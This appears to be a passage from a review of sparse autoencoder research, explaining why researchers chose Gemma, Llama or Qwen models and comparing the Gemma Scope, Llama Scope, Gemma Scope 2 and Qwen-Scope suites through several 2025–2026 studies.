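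Measuring the preference properly would require taking a random sample of SAE papers and recording which language model each one studied, who trained the SAEs, and whether the authors used the SAEs or only cited them. Repeating this for each half-year since 2023 would show when researchers changed models.

Neuronpedia's list of models is a rough guide to the supply of SAEs that researchers can browse, but weaker evidence of how many people use them. Of the 40 models on the October 2026 list, 18 are versions of Gemma, 12 of Qwen and three of Llama. The site counts base and tuned versions separately, which inflates the figure for Gemma, and only five of the 18 are Gemma 2. The list also omits Llama 3.2 1B, which circuit-tracer supports.

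### A study of Gemma, Llama and Qwen

In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (August 2026), Apoorva Upadhyaya and Sandipan Sikdar compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked whether the latents involved in harmful replies are separate from those that identify a prompt's language.

For Gemma, the researchers downloaded 42 Gemma Scope SAEs, one for each layer's residual stream. They trained their own SAEs for the other two models, 32 for Llama and 28 for Qwen. To justify using base-model SAEs on the tuned Gemma, they cited earlier evidence, including DeepMind's tests, that such SAEs transfer well.

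Llama Scope also has an SAE for the residual stream of every layer, and OpenMOSS had tested one of them on the tuned Llama. Upadhyaya and Sikdar may have passed over Llama Scope because its SAEs were trained only on web text. They followed a published recipe by Andy Arditi, in which the training text is 35% real chat, 64% general text and 1% text from a dataset used to study misaligned models.

Training their own SAEs also took fairly little compute. Each Llama SAE has 32,768 latents, or about 270 million parameters, and was trained on 500 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, all 32 took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even if the researchers reran the full Llama model for every layer, the total would be less than 3 × 10²⁰, or about half a percent of the compute DeepMind used for Gemma Scope. A group that needs one SAE per layer, at one width and one sparsity level, can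 train its own instead of using a public suite.

Using Gemma Scope therefore spared Upadhyaya and Sikdar 42 training runs, but its availability probably did not determine which models they studied, since they were willing to do 60 runs for the other two models.

The mixture of SAEs also makes their results harder to interpret. For each language and layer, they picked the five latents whose activations were most informative about whether the reply would be harmful, and the five most informative about the prompt's language. They then measured how closely the decoder directions of the two groups aligned. The harm and language directions overlapped most in late layers in Llama and Qwen, but stayed largely separate in Gemma. The researchers attribute this to a difference between the models.

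Differences between the SAEs could be part of the cause. The Gemma SAEs have 16,384 latents and were trained on mostly English pretraining text, while the Qwen SAEs have 114,688 latents and were trained partly on chat data. Gemma Scope is also least accurate on non-English text, where accuracy mattered most for this study.

The interventions leave the same doubt. Upadhyaya and Sikdar set the harm latents to zero while each model answered prompts in Hindi:

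| Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.9% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Harmful replies fell by about 70% in Llama but only 31% in Gemma. Gemma may store harmful behaviour differently, or Gemma Scope may have fewer latents that control it, since DeepMind did not train these SAEs on chat data. Repeating the Llama experiment with Llama Scope would help distinguish these explanations, because those SAEs were also trained on a base model and web text. If the effect on Llama then shrank towards Gemma's, the training text would be the likely explanation.

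### New SAEs on Llama

Llama also remained popular for research on how SAEs work. In a project led from Goodfire, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, is about concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, or form a cycle, such as the days of the week. The model's activations for these concepts lie along curves and surfaces, which a single latent direction cannot describe.

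An SAE could capture such a curve compactly, with a few latents that together span the space around it, or in pieces, with each latent responding to one stretch. To find out which happens, Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, at two widths and three sparsity levels. They kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

The researchers then added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the largest share of the curve not yet accounted for. The SAEs needed many more latents than the curve has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. SAEs can divide up the same curve in many ways, which could help explain why two SAEs trained from different seeds share so few latents.

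Neither suite would have been enough for this experiment, because Llama Scope has one design and one sparsity level, and Gemma Scope has several sparsity levels but also only one design. Bhalla and colleagues would have had to train new SAEs for either model, so the suites gave them little reason to prefer one. They used the same layer as Goodfire's earlier SAEs for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the company's experience with the model mattered more to their choice.

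In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) say they used Llama because they followed an established evaluation protocol to compare their method fairly with earlier ones. Much of their setup comes from RouteSAE, an earlier method that trains one SAE across several layers. They trained every SAE on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using the same range of layers as RouteSAE and text from the same dataset.

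ScopeSAE estimates which layer matters most for the next prediction at each token, and trains one SAE on the selected activations. With 64 active latents, inserting its reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, while inserting those of an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. To explain this surprising improvement over the original activations, Zeng and colleagues argue that the SAE removes parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. However, their method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which may account for some of the gain.

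Larger groups made similar choices. EleutherAI used Llama 3 8B for its largest test of random seeds, and Meta trained its own transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B. A public suite is less useful to people who develop SAE methods, because they have to train their own SAEs anyway.

Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B let researchers study a larger model than Gemma Scope could cover, since Gemma 2 stops at 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia ran the 70B model in response to popular demand, which is evidence of interest in the SAE but not of how many studies resulted.

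Some recent projects illustrate the different reasons for choosing a model. They are examples, not a representative sample.

| Study | Language models | Source of the SAEs | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma Scope for Gemma, their own for the others | Comparing three families |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Their own | Comparing SAE designs |
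| Zeng and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Their own | Matching earlier experiments |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2, Qwen3-8B | Released suites | Testing the suites themselves |

### Why Gemma 2 and not Llama 3.1 8B

Researchers who wanted to download an SAE and apply it often chose Gemma 2, while those who trained their own worked on Llama as well. This evidence doesn't show a general move to Gemma. At least five factors could explain the pattern: Gemma Scope's coverage, its early release, the small 2B model, the benchmarks built on Gemma, and the influence of DeepMind's researchers.

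If Gemma Scope's broader coverage were the main reason researchers used it, they should have used the parts that Llama Scope lacks. SAEBench and the probing study did use those parts, but both were evaluations of SAEs. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used SAEs to study something else and needed only the narrowest residual-stream SAE at each layer. Llama Scope also has residual-stream SAEs at every layer, and its narrowest are twice as wide.

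The 2B model's small size also explains only some of the choices. It helps explain why SAEBench and circuit-tracer started with Gemma 2 2B, since no Llama suite covered a model that small. But several other studies used the 9B version, including the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the steering experiments by Jørgensen and Hansen, and the safety study by Upadhyaya and Sikdar. Gemma 2 9B needs slightly more memory than Llama 3.1 8B, so size cannot explain its use in those studies. The 2B model may still have mattered indirectly, because researchers could develop an experiment on it and repeat the experiment on the 9B model with SAEs from the same suite.

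DeepMind's Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 88 days before the Llama Scope paper appeared. That lead would not by itself affect a choice made in 2026, but it came when the SAEBench and *AxBench* teams were probably choosing their models, since the first version of SAEBench appeared in December 2024 and *AxBench* early in 2025. For much of the second half of 2024, Gemma Scope was the only full suite for a recent model, and SAELens may not have supported Llama Scope until the winter.

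A benchmark gives researchers with new methods a reason to use the model it was run on, because they can compare their results with existing scores. Zeng and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 1B. SAEBench and AxBench probably led more researchers to use Gemma 2 for the same reason.

Researchers can also use a released suite as a baseline for their own SAEs. Like many Llama researchers, O'Neill and colleagues trained their own SAEs, but they chose Gemma 2 and compared their medical SAEs with Gemma Scope. If they had chosen Llama, they could have used Llama Scope as the baseline, but at only one sparsity level.

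Some of the research on Gemma 2 came from people close to DeepMind. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda co-wrote both Gemma Scope and SAEBench, and Nanda also co-wrote the probing study. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, and Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, who wrote SAELens, also worked on SAEBench. The people who built the suite, the benchmark and the main tools knew one another's work well, so they might have settled on a common model even if its SAEs had been less complete.

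Researchers with no obvious tie to DeepMind also chose Gemma 2, so ties to DeepMind cannot be the whole explanation. *AxBench* came from Stanford, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar work in Hannover. But they may have followed researchers who did have such ties, by using the benchmarks, notebooks and labels that already existed for Gemma 2.

These causes also reinforced one another, as they did in circuit tracing, so nobody can say precisely how much was due to the model and how much to the suite.

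Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, but DeepMind did not publish a full sparse autoencoder suite for it until December. The delay offers a partial test of why researchers used Gemma 2, because those who chose it for its quality had reason to switch at once, while those who depended on Gemma Scope had reason to wait. Two studies from 2026 suggest that dependence on Gemma Scope was common. Jørgensen and Hansen tested steering on Gemma 2 9B, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the same model eight months after the Gemma 3 suite appeared. Both groups may have wanted results they could compare with earlier work, but that work was largely built on Gemma Scope.

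### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. In the technical paper, the company presents it as a response to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models behave and to trace circuits. In the announcement, it credits the first suite with enabling research on hallucination, secrets a model knows, and training safer models. This is the developer's own list, and some of that research could have happened on another model.

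The new suite covers Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output, and a transcoder for the MLP block. Each is available with 16K or 256K latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model have more options, including residual stream SAEs with up to 1M latents. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to train the suite, roughly five times as much as for the first one. The SAEs and transcoders together have over a trillion parameters.

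Several changes address weaknesses of the first suite:

- All five models have SAEs for the instruction-tuned version. DeepMind started from the base-model SAEs and continued training them on real users' prompts, with replies written by Gemma 3.
- At the four selected layers, one combination of width and sparsity comes with several random seeds, so researchers can check whether a latent recurs.
- The SAEs use Matryoshka training, the design that did best on most of SAEBench's measures.
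- The transcoders come with and without a skip connection, and cover all five sizes instead of only the smallest.

DeepMind also made the sparsity levels more consistent. In the first suite, the penalty was a fixed amount λ for each active latent, so the same λ could produce a different L0 at each layer. The new penalty depends on the distance from a chosen target T:

penalty = λ × (2/T) × (L0 − T)²

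It is zero when the SAE uses exactly T latents and grows if the SAE uses more or fewer. Researchers comparing two layers can therefore choose SAEs with nearly the same L0.

For a few SAEs, DeepMind added a final stage of training that takes account of the language model's predictions. It inserts the reconstruction into the model and measures how far the predicted probabilities move, using a quantity called the KL divergence. The combined loss is

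loss = (E + αβ × KL) / (1 + β), with α ≈ E / KL

where E is the ordinary reconstruction error. The factor α rescales the KL term to the same size as E, and training treats it as a constant. The setting β then determines the balance. With β = 1 the two terms have equal weight, and with β = 3 the predictions count three times as much as the reconstruction. This encourages the SAE to keep the parts of an activation that affect the output, even if they are small.

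Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders for each model. These are SAEs trained on four layers together, so one latent can represent something that persists across layers. The 270M and 1B models also have cross-layer transcoders for circuit tracing.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely a project's choice of models can follow the public sparse autoencoders available. The researchers gave models 60 short patient cases and asked how urgently each person needed care. Accuracy depended on whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer freely. For example, Gemma 3 4B did better with free text, while Gemma 3 12B did better with letters. The researchers wanted to know where inside the models this difference arose.

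The researchers describe their subjects as "open models with released SAEs". They used Gemma 3 4B and 12B with Gemma Scope 2, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen-Scope. In both Gemma models, they examined the four layers for which DeepMind provides extra widths and sparsity levels. They also used a tool that translates activations into text on Gemma 3 12B, because that was the only open model for which they had one.

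The latents identified as medical were active in both formats while the models read the case, but inactive when the models chose a letter. This suggests that the format mainly matters when the model turns its assessment into an answer. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B, whose SAE left about 34% of the activation unreconstructed, compared with about 14% for the Gemma SAEs.

### The Qwen suites

Researchers were studying Qwen with SAEs before it had a full suite. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) used SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained them using EleutherAI's sparsify library with its default settings and did little beyond choosing the layers. Neuronpedia also lists Qwen SAEs by individual researchers, including Adam Karvonen and David Chanin.

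Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026. It covers seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Every layer has two SAEs, for a total of 544, all trained on the residual stream. The suite is therefore better for steering and classification than for tracing which attention or MLP block produced a result.

For the five ordinary models, the two SAEs at each layer have the same width, but one has a K of 50 and the other a K of 100. For the mixture-of-experts models, the sparser SAE has 32K latents and the other has 128K, so if the two give different results, a researcher cannot tell whether width or sparsity caused the difference.

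Alibaba presents the SAEs as tools for building models as well as for studying them. In one example, Qwen3 answered an English question partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got a reply entirely in English. The team also used latents during training. It strengthened latents for repetition to make the model produce examples of endless repetition, which are normally rare, and then trained the model to avoid them.

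A month later, a second group at Alibaba described a suite for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group chose these versions because they are closer to what people use in practice. They trained the autoencoders on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, so that others could reproduce the work, and included attention and MLP outputs. In June 2026 they said they would release the weights "in the coming months".

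The Alibaba group modelled its suite on Gemma Scope and adopted JumpReLU. Inserting its attention SAEs disturbed the model's predictions more than inserting its residual stream SAEs, whereas DeepMind had found the residual stream the hardest site. This could be because DeepMind measured attention at the separate heads' outputs, while the Alibaba group measured it after the block had mixed them. Differences between the models or the training could also be responsible.

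| Suite | Date | Models | Layers and sites | Latents per SAE | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and tuned | All layers; residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | 10 and 100; also 50 and 150 at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B; all base except the 27B | All layers; residual | 32K to 128K | 50 and 100 |
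| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, tuned | All layers and three sites for 1.7B and 4B; residual at layers 0–8 for 8B | 16K and 65K | 80 and 160 |

Google and Alibaba made sparse autoencoder suites for their own models. Llama's only full suite came from a university group. Meta later released transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, but only for one study of reasoning errors.

Neuronpedia's October 2026 list includes SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3, several of them by individual researchers, but none for Llama 4. Llama 4's size is a likely reason. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 has 109 billion parameters, which take up about 218 gigabytes at two bytes each. Researchers who had run Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU could not simply switch to Llama 4, while Google and Alibaba continued to release models small enough for them to use.
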